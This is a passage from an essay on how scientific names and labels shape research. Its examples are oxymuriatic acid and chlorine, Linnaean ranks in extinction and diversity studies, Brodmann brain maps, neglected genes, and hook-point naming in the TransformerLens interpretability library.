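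Still, listing the muriatic radical was more reasonable than it looks now. Lavoisier's table had two similar placeholders, the fluoric and boracic radicals, and in 1808 chemists isolated boron from boracic acid, which does contain oxygen. They failed to isolate the muriatic radical. In 1800 William Henry passed electricity through muriatic acid gas and obtained hydrogen, which he attributed to water in the gas. Five years later Francesco Pacchiani, a professor at Pisa, announced that an electric current could turn water into muriatic acid. If he was right, the missing radical was hydrogen, but the Galvanic Society of Paris soon published experiments against the claim.

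### Measuring water that wasn't there

When a metal reacts with muriatic acid gas, hydrogen is released. This is easy to explain if the gas consists of hydrogen and chlorine. But the accepted theory was that the acid itself contained no hydrogen, so chemists supposed that the gas also contained water, and that the metal combined with the water's oxygen and released its hydrogen.

In Paris, Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Louis Jacques Thénard set out to measure this water. Gay-Lussac and Thénard, in *On the nature and the properties of muriatic acid* (1809), reported results from three methods: 24.0%, 25.1% and 24.6% of the weight of the gas. Agreement like that would normally be good evidence that a thing exists. But all three calculations combined real hydrogen with oxygen that the theory had assigned to the wrong place. Two molecules of hydrogen chloride hold as much hydrogen as one molecule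 of water, so with modern weights the answer should come to

$$\frac{\mathrm{H_2O}}{2\,\mathrm{HCl}} \approx \frac{18}{73} \approx 24.7\%$$

They had measured, very accurately, the weight of water that wasn't there.

Next they tried to remove the extra oxygen from oxymuriatic gas with charcoal, which at high temperatures strips oxygen from many compounds. They dried the gas in a glass tube a metre and a half long, packed with a salt that absorbs moisture, and passed it slowly over strongly heated charcoal. At first muriatic acid came out, as the theory predicted. But less acid formed as the charcoal lost the hydrogen it ordinarily contains, and soon the gas passed through almost unchanged. So the hydrogen had been producing the acid, and the carbon had removed no oxygen.

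At the end of the paper, Gay-Lussac and Thénard wrote that one could suppose the gas to be "a simple body", and that this would explain the results well enough. They added, "we shall not seek to defend it", because they thought a compound explained the results better. Berthollet, their senior colleague, had also discouraged them from attacking the accepted view in public. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell later credited them with putting forward the new doctrine in 1809 (Whewell, in *Correction of the Oxygen Theory*). That is too generous, because although they were the first to have the idea, they rejected it.

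### Davy looks for the oxygen

Humphry Davy, at the Royal Institution in London, at first accepted the theory. In December 1808 he told the Royal Society that muriatic acid gas was at least one-third water, according to his papers reprinted in *The Elementary Nature of Chlorine* (1902). He tried for months to obtain the acid dry. He heated dried salts with acids and with silica, burned phosphorus in oxymuriatic gas, and added potassium to the products of similar experiments, causing explosions. He never succeeded, because dry muriatic acid, in the sense he intended, does not exist.

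By July 1810 Davy had changed his mind. He had driven the hydrogen and moisture out of charcoal, then used a battery to heat it white-hot inside the gas, and nothing had happened. Chemists thought this gas held its oxygen especially loosely. Davy repeated the experiment several times and began to doubt that the gas contained any oxygen.

Davy then looked for the oxygen in reactions where the theory predicted it would appear. Tin heated in the gas forms a fuming liquid. The theory implied that this liquid was muriatic acid combined with tin oxide, so ammonia should have separated out the oxide, but Davy found none. Phosphorus burned in the gas forms a white solid, which on the old view contained phosphoric acid. Davy treated the solid with ammonia and heated the result, expecting to drive off everything except the phosphoric acid. Instead he got a powder that did not change even at white heat.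 When he combined oxymuriatic gas with an equal volume of hydrogen, he got muriatic acid gas and only a trace of moisture, which decreased as he dried the gases more thoroughly.

In November he reported an even neater test. He burned a grain of potassium in oxygen, and it absorbed half a cubic inch. When he let in oxymuriatic gas and warmed it, the potassium formed its usual salt with the gas and released exactly half a cubic inch of oxygen. Davy argued that this oxygen came from the oxide, because the amount always matched what the oxide contained, which a defender of the old theory would struggle to explain if the oxygen came from the gas. He also dealt with bleaching, which Berthollet had attributed to oxygen in the gas. Dry litmus paper in carefully dried gas had hardly changed after two days, while similar paper in undried gas turned white at once, because the oxygen that bleached it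 came from water.

None of this proved that the gas was an element, and Davy didn't say it did. "There may be oxygene in oxymuriatic gas; but I can find none", he wrote in reply to John Murray, an Edinburgh chemist who defended the old view. Davy was using Lavoisier's own definition of an element, a substance that chemists had not been able to decompose, to dispute Lavoisier's table of elements.

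According to Whewell, both sides agreed that combining dry muriatic acid gas with ammonia would settle the argument, because water should form if the acid contained oxygen. In 1812 several chemists watched the test in Edinburgh. A slight dew appeared, much less than the old theory predicted. Chemists later found other acids without oxygen, including those of iodine and bromine, and abandoned the theory that all acids contain oxygen, which had given the element its name.

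### A name taken from a colour

Davy used the old vocabulary throughout the July paper, even while remarking that few substances had less claim to be considered an acid than oxymuriatic acid. In November, after consulting other chemists, he proposed calling the gas chlorine, from the Greek for its yellowish-green colour. Davy wrote that "names should express things and not opinions", and this name would still be correct if somebody later found that the gas was a compound, or even that it contained oxygen after all.

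Davy had considered names closer to the old one, such as "demuriatic gas", which would have shown how the gas was related to muriatic acid. But muriatic acid and its salts would then have needed new names too, and he thought that would be more confusing than giving the gas an entirely new name.

Davy and Lavoisier both wanted to get rid of names that express false ideas. Lavoisier based names on the best theory available, which helps as long as the theory lasts. Davy wanted to name substances after an obvious property, so that the names would still fit if the theory changed. But he didn't follow this rule very strictly. In the same lecture he proposed calling silver chloride "argentane" and tin chloride "stannane", with extra vowels to show the proportions of gas and metal. Those names depend on a theory of composition as much as "sulphate" does. Chemists adopted "chlorine" but not the other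 names.

### How much was the name to blame?

Cavendish had already complained in a 1787 letter, after reading the preface to the new nomenclature, that nothing serves "more to rivet a theory in the minds of learners" than building all their vocabulary on it. He also worried that every chemist with a new theory would now bring a new language, and that every discovery about composition would force chemists to rename substances. *Air and Water* adds that Cavendish's colleague Charles Blagden thought the French had followed a false analogy with the naming of plants and animals, since species stay the same for long periods while chemists kept changing their minds about composition.

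Berthollet published the mistaken composition two years before the new names appeared, so the name oxymuriatic acid can't have caused the belief. At most, it helped the belief persist.

It is hard to show that the vocabulary kept chemists attached to the theory. Berthollet helped create the vocabulary and went on using it, yet from the 1790s he openly questioned whether all acids contain oxygen. If the words had controlled what chemists could think, he should have been among the last to doubt. He did go on believing that oxymuriatic acid was a compound, but that was his own discovery, and people defend their own discoveries whatever vocabulary they use. Gay-Lussac and Thénard used the old terms to state the correct alternative, that the gas was an element, though they declined to defend it, and Davy used the same terms to refute the old theory.

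Chemists who avoided the French names also failed to recognise chlorine as an element. Joseph Priestley, one of the discoverers of oxygen, never adopted the names, and Joseph Black in Edinburgh adopted them only selectively. This comparison is weak, because Priestley kept the phlogiston theory as well as its vocabulary. If "phlogiston" is read as "hydrogen", Scheele's "dephlogisticated muriatic acid" means muriatic acid without its hydrogen, which is what chlorine is. Davy noticed this and said that Scheele's view was an expression of facts, although its terms came from a vague and unfounded theory. Scheele's name was therefore closer to the truth than the French name that replaced it, but it still didn't lead anyone to recognise chlorine as an element.

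The delay was partly due to a lack of tools. Davy's decisive experiments required potassium, which he first isolated in 1807 using the electric battery, invented in 1800. Moisture was also a problem throughout, since a little water in the apparatus was enough to produce the oxygen chemists expected. But Gay-Lussac and Thénard's charcoal experiment needed only a forge, some tubes and a drying agent, so somebody could probably have done it in the 1790s. Perhaps nobody bothered because the presence of oxygen seemed settled. A name beginning with "oxy-" can only have added to that impression, though a sentence in a textbook would have had much the same effect.

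If Scheele had called the gas chlorine in 1774, Berthollet would still have seen oxygen bubbling out of the solution and would probably have drawn the same conclusion. Davy's main argument for the name was that it would suit the gas even if the gas contained oxygen, so the name would not have corrected the mistake. Most of the delay in correcting it was probably due to the theory that all acids contain oxygen and to moisture in the experiments.

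The vocabulary did more harm by spreading the error. Lavoisier and his colleagues derived the names of salts from the names of their acids, so a mistake about one acid carried over to all its salts. Table salt was called a "muriate", so chemists took it to contain an oxygen-bearing acid. Other compounds were named "hyperoxymuriates", supposedly salts of an acid with even more oxygen. Davy had to work out which of all these compounds contained oxygen (the hyperoxymuriates do) and which didn't. Chemists would have had less to correct if the compounds had had unrelated traditional names.

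Chemists would also have lost a great deal by giving up names that describe composition. In *History of Chemistry*, Whewell praised the 1787 system as more useful than any earlier nomenclature in any science, and said that chemists used it universally for half a century. "Universally" is an exaggeration, since some British chemists were slow to adopt it. But the system worked well wherever the theory was right, as it was for sulphates and sulphites. The modern name "hydrochloric acid" also describes a composition, and nobody objects because the description is correct.

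The word "oxygen" shows that a false name can be harmless. It still means "acid-former", though chemistry students learn that hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen. The name rarely misleads people because they don't use it to work out what an acid contains. "Oxymuriatic acid" was part of a naming system designed for readers to infer a substance's composition from its name. The risk of a functional name therefore depends less on its literal meaning than on how people use it, and it grows when they treat the name as evidence or base further names on it.

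A neutral name is safer while the evidence is thin, though a newcomer can't learn from it what the thing does. If researchers choose a name that implies a theory, the theory should be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. Davy could work out from "oxymuriatic" where the oxygen should be and look for it.

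## How ranks, brain maps and gene records fixed units of study

The word "order", unlike the name oxymuriatic acid, implies almost nothing about the things it labels, so no experiment could show that beetles aren't an order. Such labels can still affect research by helping to determine what researchers count and compare, and sometimes what funders pay for. An address such as L9H9 is closer to this kind of label than to a chemical name. Biologists and brain scientists have long used such labels and still argue about how much harm they do.

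### Families and genera as things to count

In the mid-eighteenth century the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus sorted living things into nested groups and gave each level a rank. The main ranks today are domain, kingdom, phylum, class, order, family, genus and species. Ranks show how groups nest within one branch of life, since every species in a genus also belongs to the family that contains the genus, but they give very little information for comparing groups in different branches. *Walking and talking the tree of life* (2017) points out that beetles and primates are both orders, although beetles have more than 300,000 species and primates about 400. Ranks also don't measure how different groups are. Jellyfish and corals belong to separate classes of one phylum, while humans and sea urchins belong to separate phyla. Yet Quanta Magazine's *What's in a Name?* (2019) cites an analysis in which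 the classes of the jellyfish phylum differ more from each other, on average, than humans differ from sea urchins.

*Taxonomic surrogacy in biodiversity assessments, and the meaning of Linnaean ranks* (Bertrand, Pleijel and Rouse, 2006) explains how this unevenness has built up over 250 years. Linnaeus thought God had created the genera and that taxonomists had to discover them, but he regarded the other ranks as less natural. The Victorian botanists Bentham and Hooker kept most of their groups to a dozen or fewer immediate subgroups, partly for convenience. In the twentieth century, Willi Hennig wanted a group's rank to depend on its age. Taxonomists today try to disturb existing names as little as possible, so the rank of a new group depends partly on what earlier taxonomists called its neighbours.

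Researchers began counting families and genera because species are hard to count. Identifying a species takes time and expertise, and fossils often lack the necessary detail. Palaeontologists who study marine animals therefore use the genus as their standard unit, according to Marshall's *Forty years later* (2023). A family is also more likely than a single species to leave at least one fossil.

In 1979 the palaeontologist David Raup used families to estimate how many species died out at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. Some 52% of the families of marine invertebrates had disappeared. Raup took the relation between species and families from a classification of living sea urchins, assumed that it held for all marine invertebrates, and concluded that as many as 96% of species might have gone. A simplified version of the reasoning shows how much depends on the sea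 urchins. If each species dies out independently with probability $q$, a family of $n$ species disappears with probability

$$P = q^{\,n}$$

If every family had 16 species, a 52% loss of families would mean that 96% of species died out ($q$ = 0.96), which matches Raup's figure. With five species per family, the same loss would mean that 88% of species died out, and with two, 72%. Marshall prefers Steven Stanley's later estimate of 81%, which is based on genera.

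The choice of unit became harder to change once someone had built a large dataset on it. Jack Sepkoski compiled a list of marine fossil families, then spent 20 years in the library compiling a similar list of genera, with the first and last known appearance of each. Marshall credits the genus list with almost all advances in understanding the general properties of mass extinctions. *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* (2021) notes that most studies of extinction in the fossil record still count groups of a single rank, usually families or genera. Researchers also do this for living species, as in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025).

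Some of the results have survived a change of unit. In 1984 Raup and Sepkoski reported that extinctions among fossil families peaked about every 26 million years, and three years later Patterson and Smith asked in *Nature* whether taxonomy had produced the pattern. Melott and Bambach repeated the analysis with two sets of genus data in *Analysis of periodicity of extinction using the 2012 geological timescale* (2013). They found a 27-million-year cycle that ran much further back than the original one, at a significance level of about 2%. So the cycle probably didn't come from the way taxonomists had drawn families. However, taxonomists draw the boundaries of genera too, and other researchers dispute on statistical grounds that any cycle exists.

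Mistakes in the lists also seem to matter less than one might expect. Marshall describes a check of Sepkoski's entries for 941 trilobite genera, in which Adrain and Westrop found a 70% error rate. Correcting the errors barely changed the curve of diversity over time. This is reassuring about random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but less so about ranks, because specialists in one group may consistently split genera more finely than specialists in another.

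Hendricks, Saupe and colleagues (2016), in *The Generification of the Fossil Record*, raise a more basic objection to studying genera in place of species. They accept that genera are useful for communication and that a genus might be a good stand-in for its species. But they think researchers increasingly assume this without checking, and so have come to treat genera as real participants in evolution. The substitution also distorts measurements, because a genus lasts at least as long as its longest-lived species and is at least as widespread as its most widespread one. Genera with many species therefore look hardier than the species in them are.

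### One set of worms, three sets of families

Bertrand and colleagues tested how much the boundaries of families affect a measure of diversity. They used an Irish Sea survey in which biologists had collected bristle worms at 51 stations and identified nearly all of them to species. The standard classification put these worms into 49 families. Bertrand and colleagues drew up two alternatives from the same evolutionary tree, one with 15 broad families and one with 90 narrow ones. They considered both plausible, and the broad version resembles some early nineteenth-century classifications.

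For each station they calculated the Shannon–Wiener index, a common measure of diversity,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the worms that belong to family $i$. The index is zero if all the worms belong to one family, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more families. The effect is easy to reproduce for the scale worms, a group with 18 species in the survey. Suppose a net brings up one worm of each species:

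| | Broad families | Standard families | Narrow families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the whole survey | 15 | 49 | 90 |
| Families among the 18 scale worms | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Diversity index of the imagined catch | 0 | 1.34 | 2.39 |

In the real survey, too, the three classifications gave significantly different indices for the same stations. Bertrand and colleagues warn that a site that counts as highly diverse today could look much less diverse after taxonomists revise the families. This matters most when comparing studies from different decades or different groups of animals, such as worms and snails. It matters less when ranking 51 stations with a single list of families, because a shift that affects every station in the same way leaves their order unchanged.

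Counting families instead of species works for some purposes. In 1988 Richard Warwick analysed five datasets on marine animals from northern Europe and found that counting families revealed the effects of pollution about as well as counting species did. It can work badly in conservation. Bertrand and colleagues cite a South African study that compared nature reserves chosen to represent every species with reserves chosen to represent every genus or every family. The reserves chosen by species overlapped by an average of 27.7% with those chosen by genus, and by only 4.5% with those chosen by family.

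### The search for what makes a phylum

The label "phylum" has also led several groups of researchers to look for an objective definition of a phylum. Zoologists recognise about 35 animal phyla, and many believe that each has its own basic body plan. The palaeontologist Derek Briggs told Quanta Magazine that the phylum and the species both have a "rigorous currency", unlike the ranks between them. In 2016 one group compared gene activity during development in ten animals from different phyla and announced that distinctive signalling in the middle of development could define a phylum.

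Andreas Hejnol, a developmental biologist, and colleagues found statistical flaws in the analysis and objected to the question. Lineages that have been separate for hundreds of millions of years will differ in many ways, whatever taxonomists call them. A better test would have included lineages of the same age that nobody calls phyla. The rank probably contributed to the search by making 35 groups look like similar things. But zoologists were sorting animals by body plan before Ernst Haeckel coined the word "phylum" in 1866, so they might have looked for such a feature anyway.

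Palaeontologists have had similar trouble with the "Big Five" mass extinctions. Raup and Sepkoski picked out five events about 40 years ago because they seemed statistically distinct from ordinary extinction. Marshall reports that the five are not distinct, because extinctions range continuously in size, and that stopping at five was somewhat arbitrary. By then the number was so established that scientists and journalists were calling the present crisis the "sixth mass extinction".

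### Replacing the ranks

The philosopher Ereshefsky argued in *Some Problems with the Linnaean Hierarchy* (1994) that the Linnaean system had lost its foundation. Linnaeus believed that God had created the kinds of living things and that each had an essence. Biologists gave up both beliefs but kept the ranks, which Ereshefsky called "ontologically vacuous", meaning that they correspond to nothing in nature. Brigandt's *The Linnean Tradition of Classifying Organisms under Attack* reviews the longer case in Ereshefsky's 2001 book. If no fact settles whether a group of birds is a family or an order, requiring every group to have a rank leads to fruitless debates. The requirement also makes names unstable, because many names show the rank and must change when the group moves to another level. Ereshefsky proposed dropping ranks and using numbers or indentation to show which group contains which.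 Brigandt found the case convincing but wasn't sure that biologists could put it into practice.

The PhyloCode, a set of naming rules that took effect in 2020, is the most developed alternative to rank-based naming. It attaches a name to a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. A typical definition is "the smallest clade containing species A, B and C". If biologists learn that a family of beetles is really a branch of another family, the traditional rules require them either to demote and rename the first family, or to promote the second and divide its other members into new families. Under the PhyloCode, they keep both names and change only the tree.

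The *International Code of Phylogenetic Nomenclature (PhyloCode)* can operate alongside the traditional codes, and its supporters have not tried to abolish them. Its rules cover only clades and leave species names to the traditional codes. Biologists must register each new clade name in a database, which dates from June 2020 according to the Florida Museum. The PhyloCode is still in use, and in 2026 the *Bulletin of Phylogenetic Nomenclature* published proposals to amend it.

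The sage genus, *Salvia*, shows why many botanists prefer to repair a ranked classification. DNA studies revealed that five small genera, including rosemary, belong inside *Salvia*. *The challenges of classifying big genera such as Ipomoea* (Muñoz-Rodríguez, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes three possible responses. Botanists could have split *Salvia*, which would have moved more than 500 species to other genera. They could have kept the species names and named the clades under the PhyloCode, as others had suggested for the mint family in the late twentieth century, but recent publications haven't taken this up. The third response was to move the five small genera into *Salvia*, which required new names for only about 15 species. This response seems to be gaining acceptance.

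Defenders of ranks mostly agree that ranks aren't comparable across groups. Ronald Jenner, a zoologist at London's Natural History Museum, calls them "information storage boxes" and would keep them for that purpose. Briggs expects them to last because field biologists use them as a common language. This is a good defence as long as everyone knows that ranks aren't comparable. Laurin (2010), in *The subjective nature of Linnaean categories and its impact in evolutionary biology*, notes that taxonomists generally know this but people in other fields may not. A conservation biologist who downloads a list of families is therefore more likely to misinterpret it than the taxonomist who compiled it.

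### Brodmann's numbers

Brain areas are harder to dismiss as arbitrary divisions, because anatomists can see some of their borders under a microscope. In 1909 the German neurologist Korbinian Brodmann published a map of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. He stained thin slices to show the cell bodies and drew a border wherever their arrangement in layers changed. He numbered the areas up to 52, with some gaps in the human map. The numbers don't describe what the areas do, but Brodmann expected areas with different structures to have different functions, so his borders implied a hypothesis about function.

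Brain scanners later let researchers watch activity in living people, whose cells they couldn't stain. An atlas published by Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux in 1988 gave them another way to assign activity to Brodmann's areas. Talairach and Tournoux mapped the brain of one dead woman, using three coordinates measured from landmarks deep inside it. They marked Brodmann's areas on the drawings by comparing the brain's surface with his picture, without examining the cells. Imaging researchers could then stretch each volunteer's scan to fit the atlas, find the coordinates of an active spot and read off the area's number. A paper could report activity in "Brodmann area 44" without anyone having examined the volunteers' cells.

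In a 1999 study, Katrin Amunts and colleagues used a microscope to examine areas 44 and 45, which make up the speech region known as Broca's area, in ten brains. The areas differed considerably in size from person to person, and their borders didn't consistently follow the folds of the brain's surface. Coordinates on a standard brain can therefore give only a probability that a spot lies in area 44, though many papers had reported area numbers as if they had been observed.

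In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues published a new map of the cortex based on scans of 210 healthy young adults. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (2020) describes the method. The team measured the cortex's thickness, its content of myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres), its activity during tasks, and how activity in different places rose and fell together at rest. They drew a border where several of these measures changed abruptly. An algorithm refined the borders, and neuroanatomists reviewed them. The team also trained a program to find each area in an individual's scan, which allows for some of the variation between people.

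The new map has 180 areas in each hemisphere. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* reports that earlier anatomists had described 83 of them and that 97 were new. Brodmann's human map has fewer than 50 areas, so other anatomists had drawn further borders even though his numbers were standard. Areas 1, 2 and 4 on the new map keep Brodmann's names because Glasser and colleagues wanted readers to be able to connect it with older work.

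No single map has replaced Brodmann's. *Understanding the impact of preprocessing pipelines on neuroimaging cortical surface analyses* (2021) uses three common maps, with 31, 74 and 180 regions per hemisphere. *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* (2024) includes several more, one of which comes in versions with 129, 234 and 463 regions. The choice of map greatly affects studies of connections. A map with $N$ regions has $N(N-1)/2$ possible connections if every pair counts as one, which gives 4,005 for a widely used map with 90 regions and 64,620 for the 360 areas of Glasser and colleagues.

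Some researchers still treat the regions on their chosen map as the brain's own parts. *Genetic control of dynamic brain network reconfiguration during working memory* (2026) states that each of the 360 areas "corresponds to a distinct functional unit of the brain". This claim has some basis, since Glasser and colleagues used data on function to draw the borders. But the study reduces each area to one signal over time, which would hide differences between two halves of an area, as well as a process that occupied parts of two neighbouring areas.

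A new map also leaves in place the idea that the brain divides into areas with their own functions. In *Regions of the Mind* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star examined how this idea became entrenched by studying British physicians and physiologists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries who held it. Their evidence was often ambiguous, but physiologists with unclear results from animals could point to patients with brain damage, and physicians with puzzling patients could point to the animal experiments. Surgeons came to rely on both when deciding where to operate. On Star's account, critics had to dispute several kinds of work at once, and the theory came to look more certain than any one kind of evidence made it. Labels had a small part in this compared with the professions' dependence on each other.

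### Why most genes get little attention

Everyone who works on human genes uses the same list of official symbols, yet about 5% of protein-coding genes account for half of the publications. To find out why, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and the amount of its protein in cells. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes, used it to predict the number of publications on each gene in the other 10%, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

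For the 12,948 genes with complete data, the predicted and actual numbers had a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that the model put the genes in the right order. With just 15 features, the correlation was still 0.61. These features included the gene's length, the amount of RNA it produces in various tissues, its sensitivity to mutations, and whether its protein carries a signal that directs it out of the main body of the cell. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 made genes easier or harder to study by traditional methods.

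Squaring 0.64 gives about 0.41, so the features account for roughly two-fifths of the variation in the ranking. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how much technical convenience explains, but it is loose because some of the features also reflect a gene's importance. For example, a gene whose mutations do serious harm is easier to notice in an experiment, but it also matters more to the body.

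Early research on a gene had a lasting effect on how much scientists studied it. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the year of the first publication on each gene, the correlation rose to 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the number of publications on the matching genes in animals such as mice and flies.

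Importance explains part of the pattern. The most studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least studied to be sensitive to damage or to turn up in searches for genes linked to disease, but they receive about 13 times as much attention. The same features, together with the dates of the first reports on the matching genes in other species, predicted funding from the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for known links between genes and diseases alone.

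Whether a gene has a name can't explain this concentration, because Stoeger and colleagues included only genes with an official symbol. The kind of name might still matter. One neglected gene was called C1orf106, which means roughly "the 106th unidentified reading frame on chromosome 1" and, like L9H9, indicates a location but not a function. The gene has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, but for years nobody followed it up. Researchers later found that it helps hold neighbouring cells together, and it now has the functional name INAVA, for "innate immunity activator". The functional name came after the research, so the earlier name may have been more a result of the neglect than a cause.

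Stoeger and colleagues also compared the first and second members of gene families, such as AKT1 and AKT2, which are closely related and have almost identical names. The first members have significantly more publications. But the number usually reflects the order of discovery, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the appeal of a "1" and how much from an earlier start.

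The bias persists even though newer technology can test nearly all genes in one experiment. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point at which researchers drop neglected genes. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes had shown a significant change in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them. An abstract has room for only a few genes, but those 161 were much better studied than the rest. The same pattern appeared in three other kinds of experiment. The neglected genes had therefore turned up in the data, and researchers had left them out when they wrote up the results.

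Fear of being ignored doesn't seem to justify favoring well-studied genes. Since 2001, papers on less popular genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on popular ones, although Richardson and colleagues found no such advantage among papers reporting large-scale experiments. They also tested 45 factors that other scientists had blamed for the bias and found that 33 were significantly associated with which genes authors highlighted. Among the most informative were the number of earlier articles on a gene and the availability of a plasmid, a ready-made ring of DNA that saves a laboratory from building its own. In two of the four kinds of experiment, they couldn't compare genes with and without an official symbol because every gene that turned up had one.

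The pattern reappeared in 2020, when laboratories around the world began studying a new disease within months. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that the early literature left out genes flagged by large-scale experiments unless scientists had already studied those genes for other reasons.

### Why some labels lasted

Ranks have lasted largely because they are part of the names. Every species has a two-word name that begins with its genus, and every animal family's name has an ending that marks it as a family. Kevin de Queiroz, one of the founders of the PhyloCode, told Quanta Magazine that making ranks consistent across all of life would require radical changes to some of them, and that biologists are too used to the present ranks to accept this. Brodmann's borders were easier to replace because they depended on measurements,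 and scanners supplied new ones. Researchers could also switch maps by loading a different file. The genetics literature became lopsided even without a faulty standard, because each study of a gene left behind tools and background knowledge that made the next study of that gene easier.

Taxonomic ranks isolate the effect of a label best, because promoting a family to an order changes nothing about the animals. In brain imaging, new maps arrived together with new scanners, so their effects are hard to separate. In genetics, nearly every gene has the same kind of official symbol, so there is little to compare. Bertrand and colleagues came close to a controlled experiment by keeping the worms, the samples and the evolutionary tree the same and changing only where one rank fell on the tree. They showed that an arbitrary unit can change a measurement. It is less certain that such a unit also changes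 what researchers look for, since the best example, the search for the essence of a phylum, had no control group.

Attention heads are more like genes than genera. The model's design fixes their boundaries, and every head has an address, even those nobody has studied. If research on heads develops as research on genes did, it will concentrate on heads that researchers have already written about, such as L9H9, and giving every head an equally good name will do little to spread research more evenly.

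## How interpretability software names model parts

In interpretability software, a researcher can use the name of a place in a model to change what happens there. An official gene symbol only identifies a gene, so a biologist who wants to switch off the gene INAVA still needs a plasmid or some other tool.

TransformerLens, the library behind the notebook that traced the name task, has many hook points. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook point is a small module that passes its input on unchanged. A researcher can attach a function to it that saves, edits or replaces the activation at that point when the model runs. PyTorch, the framework in which researchers build most language models, already let people attach functions to any module. TransformerLens adds a text name for each hook point, so a researcher doesn't need to know how the model's code is organised. It can also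 remove the functions automatically after a run.

The hook point for the outputs of the attention heads in layer 5 is `blocks.5.attn.hook_z`. The "z" stands for each head's weighted average of values, before $W_O$ expands it. The activation is an array whose four axes are the text, the position, the head and the head's 64 numbers, so the software identifies head L5H3 by the hook name and the index 3 on the head axis. To ablate that head, the researcher writes a function containing the line `activation[:, :, 3, :] = 0` and runs the model with the function attached to the hook point.

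Removing several whole heads is almost as easy. The researcher can list more indices, or attach the function in more than one layer. It is much harder to remove one computation that several heads share when each of them also does other work, because zeroing the heads would remove the other work too. The researcher first has to find the direction $u$, of length one, along which the heads' combined output carries the shared computation. Then the edit is

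$$z \leftarrow z-(u\cdot z)\,u$$

where $z$ is the outputs of the heads laid end to end. If the heads are in the same layer, a short function at one hook point can do this, since `hook_z` holds the outputs of all twelve. But no name in the library stands for $u$, and finding it could be a research project in itself.

If the heads are in different layers, knowing $u$ isn't enough to compute $u\cdot z$ when the earlier head runs, because the product depends on the later head's output, which the model hasn't computed yet. Editing the earlier head may also change that output. This difficulty comes from the order of computation, so a better naming scheme wouldn't remove it.

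### Ready-made searches

TransformerLens also has functions that patch every activation of a given type, one at a time. The source code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) includes functions that do this for the residual stream, the outputs of attention layers and MLPs, and the queries, keys, values and outputs of single heads. For GPT-2 small and a 15-token sentence, patching the residual stream at the start of every block at every position takes 180 runs, and patching every head's output at every position takes 2,160.

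The built-in sweeps run over layers, positions and heads. Researchers can supply their own list of places and their own rule for making the change, but each entry must begin with a layer, and the function patches only that layer in each run. Patching parts of two layers together takes a little new code, which researchers need a reason to write.

In the same file, the developers say they want to localise computations because they expect a computation that is "diffuse and spread across the entire model" to be much harder to explain. They add that, on at least some tasks, patching tends to find extremely localised computation.

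That finding deserves some caution, because patching one place at a time, like ablating parts one by one, can miss a function that several parts share. Researchers may still detect such a function if patching the whole residual stream at some position restores the answer but patching any single head before it has little effect.

### One implementation for every model

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic. In the README, he recalls being "extremely frustrated" by the open-source tools then available for studying a model's internals, and credits Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, with inspiring the core features. The library's vocabulary therefore came partly from Anthropic, whose researchers had popularised the term "residual stream".

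Beginners can use the library's list of names as an initial guide to what there is to study. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* introduces the stored activations as "almost all internal activations you ever care about". That was reasonable advice for someone starting on GPT-2, but it also directs newcomers' attention to the activations the library stores.

Most open models come with code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains a library for running them. Before version 3.0, TransformerLens instead loaded every model's weights into its own single implementation of a transformer. GPT-2 and Llama, a family of models from Meta, therefore ran on the same program, and their parts had the same names. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this a beautiful design in theory, because researchers could write their analysis once and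 use it everywhere.

Somebody had to reimplement each new architecture and check the result, as the developers explained in Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, an appeal for money to replace the system. Any difference from the original could introduce a bug. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen families of models, and users kept asking for others. The old standard therefore restricted research, because a model was unavailable until somebody adapted it to the uniform scheme.

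### Version 3.0 and the new names

Jonah Larson, the primary maintainer, announced version 3.0 on April 17, 2026. It keeps the Hugging Face implementation of each model and wraps it in an adapter that records where the model's embedding, attention layers, MLPs and other parts are located. The library then places hook points around those parts. At release it covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

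The new version also changed the names. The residual stream at the start of the first block used to be `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. Every part has the same pair of endings, `hook_in` and `hook_out`. Larson presents the change as a matter of uniformity, but the new name also drops the reference to a residual stream and identifies only the block's input, so it would suit a block with no residual stream.

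The old names still work as aliases, so existing code can find the same place. Larson calls the aliases "not a permanent fixture" and may remove them in version 4.0. That would affect old notebooks and other resources, such as sparse autoencoders that researchers have filed under the old hook names. Still, a table of aliases makes names easier to change in software than in botany, where herbarium labels have no such table built in when botanists move 500 species to another genus.

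A less visible change in TransformerLens 3.0 altered the numbers that the names refer to. The old version adjusted a model's weights on loading. Among other things, it subtracted the average from every vector that a part adds to the stream. This changes the stream's coordinates but not the predictions of a model like GPT-2, because layer normalisation subtracts the average anyway. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. Two researchers could therefore correctly read the same hook point in GPT-2 and get different numbers.

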